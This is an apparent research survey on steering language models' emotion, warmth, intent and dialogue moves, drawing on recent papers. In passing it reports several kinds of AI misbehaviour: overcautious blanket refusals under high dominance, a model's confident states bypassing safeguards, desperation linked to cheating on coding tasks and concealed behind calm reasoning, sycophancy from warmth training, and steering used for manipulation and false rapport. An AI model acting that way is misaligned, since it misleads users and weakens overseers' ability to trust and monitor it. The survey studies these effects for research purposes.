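The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table shows the reported changes from a neutral setting.

| Outcome | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on logic, coding and maths | 3.4% higher with positive valence | 4.7% higher at +3 | Up to 14.5% higher, at a level that depends on difficulty |
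| Harmful, biased or false output | 52.7% lower at −3 | 21.7% lower at −3 | 68.3% lower on average with high dominance |
| Overall success of a multi-step agent | 16.0% higher at −3 | 16.7% higher at +3 | 28.0% higher at +3 |

These are relative changes, so a rise in accuracy from 57.5% to 60.7% on one logic test counts as a 5.6% improvement. They also compare the neutral setting with the best of several others, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

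No mood was best for everything. Slightly positive valence helped with single problems, but slightly negative valence reduced safety risks and helped the multi-step agent, which had separate parts for making plans, judging them and carrying them out. Slightly negative valence made this agent's plans 33.2% more likely to be workable, while strongly positive valence made it revise them less often. A shop that made its agent more cheerful might therefore make it less careful about checking its plan for tracing the parcel.

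Emotion also seemed to matter more in tasks with several steps. The gap between the best and worst valence settings was 145.2% of the average success rate for the agent, compared with 71.2% for single problems. The study interprets this as emotional biases building up along a chain of decisions. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and a gap this large means some settings nearly stopped the agent from working.

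Some of the safety gains are of limited use, because high dominance turned many replies into general refusals, which avoid harm but don't help a customer. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, highly excited or confident states could instead bypass the model's safeguards. The finding about low arousal has more support. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which steers along directions for valence and arousal, also found that lowering arousal raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests above its starting level of 86.5%. This fits the effect of "calm" in Claude.

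The study also compared its chosen features with random ones. On a logic test, the gap between the best and worst valence settings was 34.1% of average performance with the chosen features, but only 3.4% with random ones, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the results. But the study didn't compare E-STEER with a dense direction built from the same pairs of prompts, so there's no evidence that sparse features gave more precise control over judgement than the dense direction would.

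### Side effects in the 2024 bias tests

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) had already found that sparse features can affect judgements outside their apparent subject. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. They first looked for strengths that did little damage to general knowledge, and found that a range of −5 to 5 on their scale worked for all 29.

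Even in this range, the features had unexpected effects. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by 3.9%. A "warm" feature that behaved like this could affect how generous an agent was with refunds, even if it was never active in conversations about money.

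Steering can also have good side effects. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in nine categories, including a 17% drop for age, with no loss of accuracy on the same test. In preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting had intended and unintended effects comparable to those of feature steering. The researchers had applied steering to the user's question as well as the reply, and suggested that steering only the reply might give cleaner results.

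### Warmth and sycophancy

The best evidence on warmth comes from training rather than steering. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with verifiable answers. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on medical questions.

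The damage was greater for users who were sad or mistaken. When a message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 when the message contained both a false belief and an emotion. A warm agent would therefore be least reliable for customers who are, for example, upset and wrong about a delivery date.

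Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any change of style would increase errors. They trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the replies, and the resulting error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, maths and refusing harmful requests, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on knowledge. A shop that relied on such tests could easily miss the increase in errors.

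Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead also tended to lower accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. For users with false beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in one model.

It is an open question whether steering an agent to be warmer also leads it to make more errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversations, so models may learn to associate warmth with agreement. A dense direction built from warm replies could easily capture both warmth and agreement. Sparse features might separate them, since an SAE might have one feature for kindness and another for agreeing. Researchers could test this by using different methods to make agents equally warm, then comparing how often the agents make errors with upset users who hold false beliefs.

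Some evidence suggests that sycophancy can be controlled separately. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested dense vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic, that were not designed to affect sycophancy. The best of the critical roles reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, even though the two vectors were almost perpendicular. An operator could try adding one of these roles to a warm agent, but would need to test the combination because a skeptical agent might also start to doubt customers who are telling the truth.

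Steering can also add warmth where it makes no sense. In an example from *From Passive to Persuasive*, which steers with dense directions, one person asked another who they were sledding with. When the other answered "My roommates", the steered model replied that it was so happy to hear that, and that the other person had grown up into an amazing person. In another exchange, about plans for the beach, it invented a story about men who had been drinking all day. According to the study, this happens because a fixed vector pushes towards a trait whether or not the situation calls for it.

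### Emotion in bargaining

Controlling an agent's emotion could also change how it influences other people. *From Passive to Persuasive* tested this in 5,155 conversations based on real bargaining over second-hand goods. A steered Llama model played the buyer and a Mistral model played the seller. The paper compared the steered buyer with a buyer prompted to bargain skilfully and politely.

The steered buyer sounded more cooperative than the prompted buyer. It used indirect requests more often (37% of cases vs. 24%), expressed gratitude more often (44% vs. 38%), and used blunt language less often (19% vs. 30%). The economic effect was tiny, with the average price improvement rising from 0.40% to 0.52%, a difference of 12 cents on a $100 item.

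Even that difference may not come from tone. The steering vector began with two examples, a cooperative buyer who suggests meeting at around $70 and an uncooperative one who refuses to go above $60. The vector could therefore encode a willingness to pay more as well as a friendlier manner. This might help explain why, in a separate trial on 100 conversations, the share that ended in agreement rose from 41% with the weakest steering to 78% with a stronger setting.

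In the longer negotiations, the seller was prompted to consider a counter-offer if the buyer was polite and gave good reasons, and to stand firm if the buyer was rude. Politeness could therefore work simply because the seller was following instructions. No people took part in the bargaining, so the results are weak evidence about whether a steered agent could talk a customer into a worse deal.

### Whether operators should have this control

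The strongest argument for allowing emotional control is that it might make agents behave better. Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could reduce cheating on coding tasks. It also proposes monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a spike in the desperation vector triggers closer checks. One vector could give warning of bad behavior in many situations, including behavior that nobody thought to put on a list of forbidden actions.

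Controlling an agent's emotion might also make it harder to manipulate. *EvoEmo* (2025) argues that negotiating agents can be manipulated if they only react emotionally to the other side. It uses reinforcement learning to find better emotional strategies, but the argument also applies to steering. For example, a shop might want its agent to stay calm when a customer uses anger to try to get a refund they aren't owed.

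The argument for limiting these tools is that they can also be used against users. *From Passive to Persuasive* warns that they could serve manipulation, emotional exploitation and false rapport on a large scale, and calls for audits and constraints on behavior before anyone deploys them. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* also acknowledges possible misuse, but says its own work doesn't target persuasion.

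Anthropic further warns that training a model not to express an emotion may leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to conceal it. That warning is about training, but the "desperate" model's composed reasoning shows that a calm tone is poor evidence of good conduct. Anthropic also notes that attributing human emotions to a model can lead to misplaced trust or over-attachment. An operator who turned up affection to keep users talking would encourage this.

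Most arguments for controlling an agent's emotion concern its own conduct, while most arguments for limiting that control concern its effect on users. This suggests judging an edit partly by its purpose. Keeping an agent calm during a difficult task is easier to defend than making it sound hurt when a customer tries to cancel an order. But good intentions aren't enough, since the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments became less accurate even though nobody had tried to make them deceptive. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current oversight focuses too much on testing models before release and neglects changes companies make afterwards. A shop that turned up its agent's warmth would be making such a change, and should at least test how the agent responds to upset customers who have their facts wrong.

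## Controlling intent and discourse structure

A warm agent can still respond wrongly, because it also has to understand what the user meant, choose the next move and produce that move. These tasks are separate, and an agent can do well at one and badly at another. When a customer asks whether anyone is looking into a late parcel, for example, the agent has to recognise a request for help, decide to ask for the order number, and then ask for it. The best-developed work on all three tasks uses dense directions. Less work has used sparse features, and most of it covers kinds of question and single linguistic traits such as politeness.

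### Reading what the user meant

People often share something without saying what response they want. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote 120 messages in which someone shows a language model something they made. Half the senders want recognition and half want criticism. The two versions of each message end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before that differs. In one version the sender is proud of the birdhouse, and in the other they would rather hear about its flaws now than later.

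Kwon trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the last token before the reply. Each intent had eight wordings, and Kwon always tested the probe on wordings left out of its training. It still identified the intent with 1.00 accuracy, while a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, which is about chance. The probe did equally well on five other models. It also scored 0.99 on two models without any chat training, so they had learned to represent this kind of intent from ordinary text.

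Only the senders who wanted criticism gave an instruction ("be blunt"), so the probe might have detected instructions instead of intent. When Kwon rewrote the messages so that both kinds contained an instruction, the probe scored at least 0.90 on all four models tested, compared with 0.69 for word counts. In a harder test, senders only hinted at their intent by saying that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 0.87–0.95 and word counts 0.65. But birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have detected warmth instead. A probe trained on warm messages scored 0.83 on neutral ones in the small Qwen model but only 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence is weaker for implied intent than for stated intent.

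Despite having this information, the small Qwen model met the wish for recognition only 65% of the time and gave unrequested feedback in its other replies. When Kwon steered it with a dense direction taken from a probe, the rate rose to 98%. Three people rated a sample of the replies without knowing which were steered, and their ratings showed a similar rise, from 71% to 100%.

Steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, did not work properly and tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon attributes this to the average activation for these messages, which also contains the model's tendency to respond to them with feedback. The edit that worked used the probe's direction at layer 30, so it changed both the direction and the layer. A sweep over layers suggests that the layer matters a good deal: steering at layer 24 left the rate at 67%, while steering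 at layer 28 raised it to 100%. A difference of means might therefore still work at a later layer.

Three of the six models had almost no problem to fix:

| Model | Wish for recognition honoured, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

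The same steering also reduced feedback when the sender explicitly asked for criticism. The share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the direction represents the sender's intent rather than simply suppressing feedback, since it is almost perpendicular to a direction for offering feedback. That is weak evidence, because two nearly perpendicular vectors can have much the same effect on a reply, as with the critical roles that reduced sycophancy. Either way, an operator who used this steering would have an agent that ignores a direct request.

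Telling the small Qwen model what the sender wanted raised the rate to 93%, which is not clearly different from the 98% achieved with steering. Combining the two gave 100%. A vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to help. Steering may therefore be most useful where the operator can't change the prompt or doesn't know the user's intent in advance, though the second case would also require a way to choose the steering direction.

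The contrast closest to a complaint about a parcel is between people who want sympathy and people who want a solution. When senders explicitly asked to be heard and not advised, steering raised the small Qwen model's compliance rate from 70% to 98%. When the context only implied this, a probe could still detect the intent with an accuracy of 0.71–0.86, but steering changed the replies no more than random directions did. A customer who writes "Is anyone even looking into this?" belongs to this second group. Even for recognition and criticism, steering was only slightly more effective than random directions. Over 24 messages, steering the small Qwen model in opposite directions changed the number of replies with feedback by 14, compared with 13 for the most effective of 48 random directions.

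### Choosing the next move

In older dialogue systems that chose a move before wording it, a component called the dialogue manager made the choice. Simple versions followed a fixed plan or filled in a form, with slots for things like an order number. Later versions kept a belief state, a set of probabilities for what the user might want, because speech recognition was unreliable. A policy then picked the action with the best expected result. Language models have no separate dialogue manager.

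Making the decision separately again would let a shop read the chosen move before the agent answered, overrule it, or change the policy without retraining the model. But a second component makes its own mistakes, and a model that has already processed the whole conversation may not need one.

Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-IM*, tried to recover the old division of labor inside language models that accept speech, without changing the models' weights. They used three collections of conversations in which one participant gives instructions and the other follows them. In MapTask, for example, the giver describes a route and the follower draws it on a slightly different map. The researchers sorted the followers' turns into five moves:

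- **Acknowledge:** show that you have heard.
- **Check:** confirm an instruction.
- **Explain:** give information about your own situation.
- **Query:** ask for information.
- **Reply:** answer a question or a check.

The controller that chooses between these moves is a small network with about half a million parameters. It averages the model's activations over each turn and uses the result to update a running state z:

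z(new) = a × z(old) + b

Both a and b depend on the latest turn. Each entry of a is always between 0 and 1, so the influence of older turns gradually fades. If one entry stays at 0.8, a turn's contribution to the matching entry of the state falls to about half after three more turns. The controller uses the state to compute a probability for each move and to estimate how long the reply should be.

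The controller matched the human follower's next move 60% of the time on average, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common move. GPT-4o, given a few examples, did no better than that baseline, and a classifier that used the transcript's words reached 57%. A simple probe on the model's activations scored 58%, and the controller beat it on only one of the three datasets. The running state therefore added little to what was already in the activations at the latest turn.

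People don't always make the same move in the same situation, so no controller could score 100%. After the question "do you see what I mean", one follower said "yeah" and another asked whether to go straight up first. Avsian and colleagues estimated a ceiling from how often followers made the most common move, and the controller came within 0.07 of it where followers mostly agreed and within 0.03 where they didn't. They attribute the remaining gap to free choice. That may be too strong. The ceiling seems to depend only on the type of the giver's last move, so a controller that used more of the conversation could in principle exceed it.

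The human move isn't always the best one either. In one MapTask conversation, the giver told the follower to walk to the Roman baths, and the follower said "Uh-huh". One instruction later, it turned out that the follower's map had no Roman baths. A controller that imitated this follower perfectly would repeat the mistake. Likewise, a controller trained on a shop's staff chats would copy whatever the staff do badly, such as apologising when they should ask for the order number. Avsian and colleagues suggest choosing moves by how much they help with the task, but leave that to future work.

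Without steering, the models' replies matched the human move only 34.4% of the time, although the controller could predict that move from the same activations much more often. This resembles the gap that Kwon found. Because the controller learned from labelled conversations to predict what people do, the gap doesn't show that the models had selected the right move internally but didn't produce it.

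### Producing the chosen move

Once the controller has chosen a move, the system steers the model towards it with a dense direction. To find the direction for a query, Avsian and colleagues measured how the activation changes between the last token before a reply and the reply's first token. They compared the average change at the start of queries with the average for all other moves, and adjusted for how much the changes vary among replies of the same kind:

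w = Σ⁻¹ × (mean change for queries − mean change for other moves)

Σ is the covariance matrix of that variation. Suppose the two means differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, and the variance within each group is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. Then w is (0.5, 2), which gives the second dimension four times the weight of the first. A plain difference of means would weight them equally, even though the first varies a lot for reasons unrelated to queries.

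When Avsian and colleagues told the system which move the human had made, it produced that move 60.0% of the time. The best alternative, which had the model write several candidate replies from a few examples and then picked one, scored 49.6%. All the directions came from MapTask and worked on the other two datasets without adjustment. The language model that judged the replies correctly labeled only 78.5% of the human followers' own turns, so 60.0% is a better result than it looks.

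However, the comparison seems to lack a plain instruction such as "ask a question". Avsian and colleagues list scores for direct prompting, but these match the unsteered models' scores in a later test where no method was given the right move. An instruction naming the move might have scored considerably higher.

Some moves were much easier to produce than others. On MapTask, steering one Qwen model towards a query raised the share of queries from 5% to 96%, and steering towards an explanation raised the share of explanations from 7% to 70%. Steering towards a reply worked only 14% of the time, because the direction for replying overlaps with the direction for acknowledging. The system therefore leaves the model unsteered whenever the controller chooses a reply. A shop agent would be unsteered for much of its work, since customers mostly ask questions that call for replies.

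The models' turns were also too long. Human followers typically used two or three words for moves such as acknowledging, while the models used about 25. To find a direction for ending a turn, Avsian and colleagues took the average activation of turns after which the other person spoke and subtracted the average for turns after which the same person continued. Varying how much of this direction they added changed the average length of a reply smoothly, from 71.3 words down to 10.4. But using it to shorten explanations overwhelmed the direction for explaining, and the success rate for that move fell from 76% to 28%. The full system shortens only acknowledgments, queries and replies.

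In the final test, each method had to choose the next move itself. The complete system matched the human's move 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for models fine-tuned on human replies and 34.4% for unsteered models. The near tie with fine-tuning depends on one fine-tuned model's score of 25.0% on one dataset. Without that pairing of model and dataset, the averages would be 49.3% for fine-tuning and 46.7% for the system. The system's advantage is that an operator can see which move it chose.

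A method that adds a learned vector without first choosing a move scored 34.2%, about the same as no steering. This makes sense, because an agent that asks a question at every turn is no better than one that never does. The fixed vector for empathy that produced the odd remark about sledding had the same weakness. Choosing a move first doesn't help if the choice is poor. When another language model chose the move and a prompt described it, the score was 27.6%, worse than with no steering. In the selection test, language models had chosen the same move as the human only about 40% of the time, so this low score doesn't show that prompts are bad at producing moves.

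### Sparse features for kinds of question

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) is the closest work on this topic that uses sparse features. The prompt asks a model for one question that would deepen a discussion, and steering determines which of seven kinds of question it asks, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. In a shop's chat about a missing parcel, a comparable choice would be between asking when the parcel was due and asking whether a neighbour might have it.

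Most of the methods described so far select features by comparing their average strengths. Morise compares how often each feature is active. If a feature is active with probability p in one set of texts and q in another, the difference between the sets is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain it is whether the feature will be active. The result is 0 if the feature is equally common in both sets and 1 if it is always active in one and never in the other. A feature that is active in 50% of questions about evidence and 10% of other questions scores about 0.15.

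Morise sums these differences over all the features and uses the SAE's weights to estimate how a small edit would change the total. The method then builds a steering vector one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that should bring the model closest to the target questions. It rejects features that would move the model too far from questions in general.

The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B asked the intended kind of question on 200 discussion topics. Both sparse methods edited layer 31. The older one selects features by differences in their average strength.

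| Question about | Morise's method | Older sparse method | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes or background | 100.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 92.5% | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Implementation | 100.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Evidence or examples | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 94.0% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

These results are unusually good for sparse features, which did far worse than prompting on AxBench. Results were more mixed on Llama 3.1 8B, where the features beat the prompt on evidence (85.0% to 54.5%) but lost on causes (44.0% to 85.5%).

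The comparison favors the features in two ways. Morise reports the best score among the steering strengths that kept the questions fluent, while the prompt had no strength to adjust. The language model that judged the results had also filtered the example questions used to find the features, so the features may be tuned to how that model classifies questions. The prompt's 25.5% on scope seems to reflect a misunderstanding of the word more than a limit of prompting, and a clearer instruction might raise it. The test also didn't include a dense direction, so we can't tell from it whether sparsity helped.

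Morise's task also leaves out most of what makes a dialogue move difficult. The prompt always asks for a question, so the task doesn't test whether the features can turn an apology into a question or detect when a question is needed. There is also no previous conversation to respond to.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* is closer to conversation in one respect. Alongside its surprise feature, it examines habits such as asking and then answering a question, changing perspective and reconciling opposing views. Turning up the feature improved the model's accuracy and activated a wider range of features associated with personality and expertise. But all this happens in the model's reasoning before it answers, so it is not evidence that the same feature would improve an exchange with a customer.

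### Relations between sentences

The second clause gives a result in "Your parcel is late, so I've refunded the postage" and a contrast in "Your parcel is late, but I can't refund the postage". An operator might want an agent to explain its reasons more often, or to stop adding "but" after every apology.

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) studied how GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, handles discourse relations. Miao and Kan gave the model an opening such as "Bob is hungry", a connective, and two possible endings. The right ending is that he goes to the canteen if the connective is "so", and that the canteen is closed if it is "but". They ran the model with "but", replaced some of its internal signals with those from the "so" run, and checked whether its preference moved towards the ending where Bob goes to the canteen. This is the same idea as resampling, but applied to connections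 between the model's components and without an SAE.

They measured success by

faithfulness = (preference for the right ending after the replacement) / (the full model's preference)

If the full model favors the right ending by 4 points and the edited model favors it by 3.6, faithfulness is 90%. Averaged over 13 relations, about 200 connections were enough to reach roughly 90% faithfulness, and Miao and Kan estimate that the circuits contain around 0.2% of the model's connections. The same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. A circuit for a different task, identifying which person in a sentence receives something, levelled off at about 50% faithfulness.

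The overlap between relations is a problem for control. When Miao and Kan compared the 200 most important connections for each relation, any two relations shared 80 to 120 of them. Editing the whole circuit for contrast would therefore disturb much of the circuit for cause. The circuits also transferred least well to the only dialogue collection, chat logs from players of the board game Catan. One failure involved the message "yay!!!!!" and another involved a sentence with no subject. Informal exclamations and missing subjects are rare in the newspaper text that the circuits came from but common in customers' messages.

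Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, examined two discourse relations in chat models from the Llama and Mistral families. The model had to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where "so" calls for "able" and "yet" would call for "unable". To keep the model from relying on the connective alone, they also used openings such as "She breaks rules", after which "so" goes with "unable".

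They too replaced activations with those from a contrasting sentence. In Llama, replacing the activation at "so" or "yet" could flip the answer only in the early and middle layers. At the last token before the answer, the layers' output began to carry the decision at around layer 15 of 32, and later layers mostly passed it on. Editing the connective's activation in a late layer would therefore be too late to change how the sentence continues. Some layers also pushed towards one answer whether or not it was correct, so an edit there could seem to control discourse when it only made the word "unable" more likely.

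The important connections also varied with the prompt. Of the 1,000 most important, 51% were the same with and without examples in the prompt, and the share fell to 33.9% for sentences with negative verbs. Someone who found the right connections with one prompt might have to search again after rewriting the prompt.

Both studies supply the connective and examine what the model does next. A dialogue agent has to choose the connective itself, or express the relation without one. Knowing where a model processes "but" could help an operator change how the model continues after that word, but it doesn't show the operator how to make the model give reasons more often.

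In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to look for features in Llama 3.1 8B that correspond to 18 linguistic phenomena, from plural nouns to politeness. For each phenomenon, they wrote sentences that contained it and matching sentences that didn't, then searched for features that were active only on the first set. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well a feature detects its phenomenon, the best features scored 100 for causality, 98.1 for politeness, 93.3 for contrast and 92.5 for discourse markers, which are words that organise a text or conversation.

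At least for contrast, this may only mean that the feature detects the word "but". One of the sentences is "I wanted to go out, but it was raining". One matching version omits "but", and the other replaces it with "then". A feature that was active only on "but" would pass both tests.

Jing and colleagues then tested five features for control by setting each one to 10 or to 0. A language model judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the output, and randomly chosen features served as a comparison. If P is the success rate with the chosen feature and R the rate with random ones, the two effects are

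effect of raising = (P − R) / (1 − R)

effect of removing = (P − R) / P

and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. Raising the politeness feature succeeded 60% of the time, against 32% for random features, so the effect is 0.28/0.68, or about 0.41. Removing it succeeded 44% of the time, against 20%, which gives 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55. The harmonic mean is 0.469, which Jing and colleagues write as 46.9.

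| Feature | Raised | Random features raised | Removed | Random features removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% | 46.9 |
| Linking verbs | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% | 8.3 |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% | 6.9 |

Politeness was the only clear success, but it has more to do with tone than with structure. Raising the causality feature succeeded in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 10 of 50 for random features, a gap that could easily be chance. The causality feature in this test also has a different identification number from the one that detected causality perfectly. Jing and colleagues didn't try to control contrast or discourse markers.

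Removing a feature may have had little effect because other features do the same job. Jing and colleagues tried changing up to four simile features or four politeness features at once within one layer, but this worked barely better than changing random features. They also report that people could not easily see the effect of changing a single feature, so they used a language model as the judge. Users of a dialogue agent probably wouldn't notice such a change either.

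### Features that last longer than a word

Sparse features may be poor at controlling intent and structure partly because of how researchers train SAEs. An ordinary SAE treats each token as a separate example, so nothing in its training favors features that stay active for a whole sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why so many features represent trivial things, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. They list a speaker's intent among the things that should stay steady from one token to the next.

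Their SAE reserves 20% of its features for steady, high-level content and leaves the rest to track individual words. During training it looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts. An extra term in the loss rewards the high-level features for being similar within a pair and different between texts. In one direction, the term for a single pair is

−log [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + …) ]

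where s₁ is the similarity between a token's high-level features and those of the token just before it, and s₂, s₃ and so on are its similarities to tokens from other texts. With just one other text, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of about 0.37, while two similarities of 0.5 give 0.69. Comparing different texts matters because otherwise the SAE could satisfy the term by giving every token the same high-level features.

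On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE and ordinary designs both captured 75% of the variance. The new SAE's high-level features were more useful for identifying a text's subject and which passage a token came from. When Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts, these features switched at the boundaries, although a few stayed active into the next text.

The high-level features also improved steering. Across 30 features, they gave a better combination of success and coherence than ordinary SAE features. They also worked over a wider range of strengths, whereas ordinary features often had no effect until they made the model repeat a word. Steering normally holds a feature at a raised level for the whole reply, which is closer to how a feature trained to stay active naturally behaves.

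Bhalla and colleagues didn't test intent or conversational moves, and their approach may suit intent better than discourse relations. A customer's intent usually stays the same for a whole message, so a steady feature could represent it well. A relation such as contrast may depend on a single "but", which the word-level features would probably represent instead.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains an SAE on the average activation over an entire turn. Its features describe a turn's topic, style and behavior more completely than ordinary features do, and researchers can use them to trace influence between turns instead of between tokens. A turn is also the natural unit for choosing a move, and the LATENT-IM controller reads turns in the same averaged form. But averaging hides the order of events within a turn. A feature for the whole turn could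 show that the shop's reply contains both an apology and a request, but not where each begins and ends. To produce them in the right order, an operator would still need to steer different parts of the reply differently.

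## Keeping control over many turns

Nearly all the results so far concern a single reply, but a customer chasing a late parcel may exchange ten or twenty messages with the shop's agent. An edit that suits the first reply may fade, make later replies repetitive, or become inappropriate once the parcel arrives.

### What changes after the first reply

If an edit made a reply suitably warm 95% of the time and turns were independent, the chance of 20 suitable replies in a row would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

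Real turns aren't independent, so the 95% success rate per turn doesn't determine how many conversations go well throughout. A 20-turn conversation has one failure on average. The share of customers who get 20 suitable replies could be anywhere from 0%, if every conversation has exactly one failure, to 95%, if the edit fails on every turn in 5% of conversations and never in the rest.

Turns depend on each other partly because the agent's earlier replies become part of its input. A warm reply gives the agent an example to continue from, so early success can make later success more likely. Early damage can also spread. If a strong edit makes the agent write "so sorry, so sorry", that phrase is in the input on the next turn, while the edit pushes the agent towards the same words again.

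The edit can also persist in stored activations. For each token, every layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to find and retrieve information about that token when it processes later ones. Most systems save these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If an edit was active during the agent's second reply, the layers after the edit computed their keys and values from altered activations, and the model may still be using them on turn ten. If the system clears the cache and reprocesses the conversation without the edit, the edit can affect later replies only through the words it helped produce.

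The right reply also changes during a conversation. An apologetic tone suits a customer whose parcel is missing but sounds odd once the parcel has arrived, and the agent needs to ask for the order number only once. A clamp holds its feature at the same level throughout, whereas the emotion vectors in Claude track the emotion relevant to the current text, and LATENT-IM selects a new move for every turn.

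### Topics over 20 turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, designed a dense direction to leave out whatever a concept's examples share with those of other concepts. They start with the average activation for the concept minus the average across many concepts. They then compute a matrix S for each concept, which records how far its examples spread from the overall average in every direction, and combine the matrices:

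A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target's examples vary much more than the other concepts' examples, and r controls the penalty for shared variation. The method keeps only the part of the original difference that lies along these directions. This should mostly remove topics and styles that vary in every concept's examples.

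To check this, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The unfiltered direction's AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered direction scored 0.543, or 88% of its score on balanced data. A filter like this might have removed the food-related content from Gerlach's cheerful direction without an SAE.

The method also beat prompting at expressing emotions in single replies, a comparison missing from the earlier emotion studies. It scored 80.1 out of 100 on Qwen3-8B, against 66.3 for prompting, and 89.4 on Gemma 2 9B, against 76.7. However, the sample prompt is an instruction to focus on incorporating the concept throughout responses, which is an awkward way to request an emotion such as sadness. Each steering score is also the best result from a range of steering strengths.

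The conversation test steered Qwen3-8B towards one of five topics, such as islands, mathematics or negative art criticism. In each of 30 conversations per method, the model answered an opening request and then 19 follow-ups that only made sense in context. A reply succeeded if a judge gave it at least 1 out of 2 on each of topic and fluency. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

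| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered direction | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |

With the difference of means, replies expressed the concept about as often at the end of the conversation as at the start, but the method failed because the text fell into repetitive loops. The system prompt produced fluent replies, but they increasingly left out the concept.

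The filtered direction finished nine points ahead of the prompt, but with only 30 conversations the lead could easily be due to chance. After the first turn, the judge also stopped checking whether replies addressed the user's message, so a fluent paragraph about islands that ignored the question would still count as a success.

Even the filtered direction might fail at least once in most conversations. If its success rate fell steadily from 93% to 80% over 20 turns and the turns were independent, about 5% of conversations would succeed on every turn. The actual share is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations.

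### Repeating the instruction

*DIAL* (2026) presents a learned adapter, a small network that reads a written instruction and edits the model's activations as it writes. It uses neither sparse features nor a fixed dense direction. The adapter learns to imitate a mixture of the model's word probabilities with and without the instruction in its prompt:

p(α) ∝ p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α

At α = 1, the mixture is the ordinary prompted model. Suppose the next word must be either "sorry" or "okay", and an instruction to be warm raises the probability of "sorry" from 20% to 50%. The mixture gives "sorry" a probability of 33% at α = 0.5 and 80% at α = 2. The adapter can therefore be trained at intermediate strengths, for which a difference of means has no examples.

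The conversation test combined the ten AxBench requests for each concept into one ten-turn conversation and specified the concept once. The adapter scored 1.55 out of 2 for expressing the concept in the first turn, 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. A prompt scored 1.44 in the first turn, 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, barely above the 0.16 of an unsteered model.

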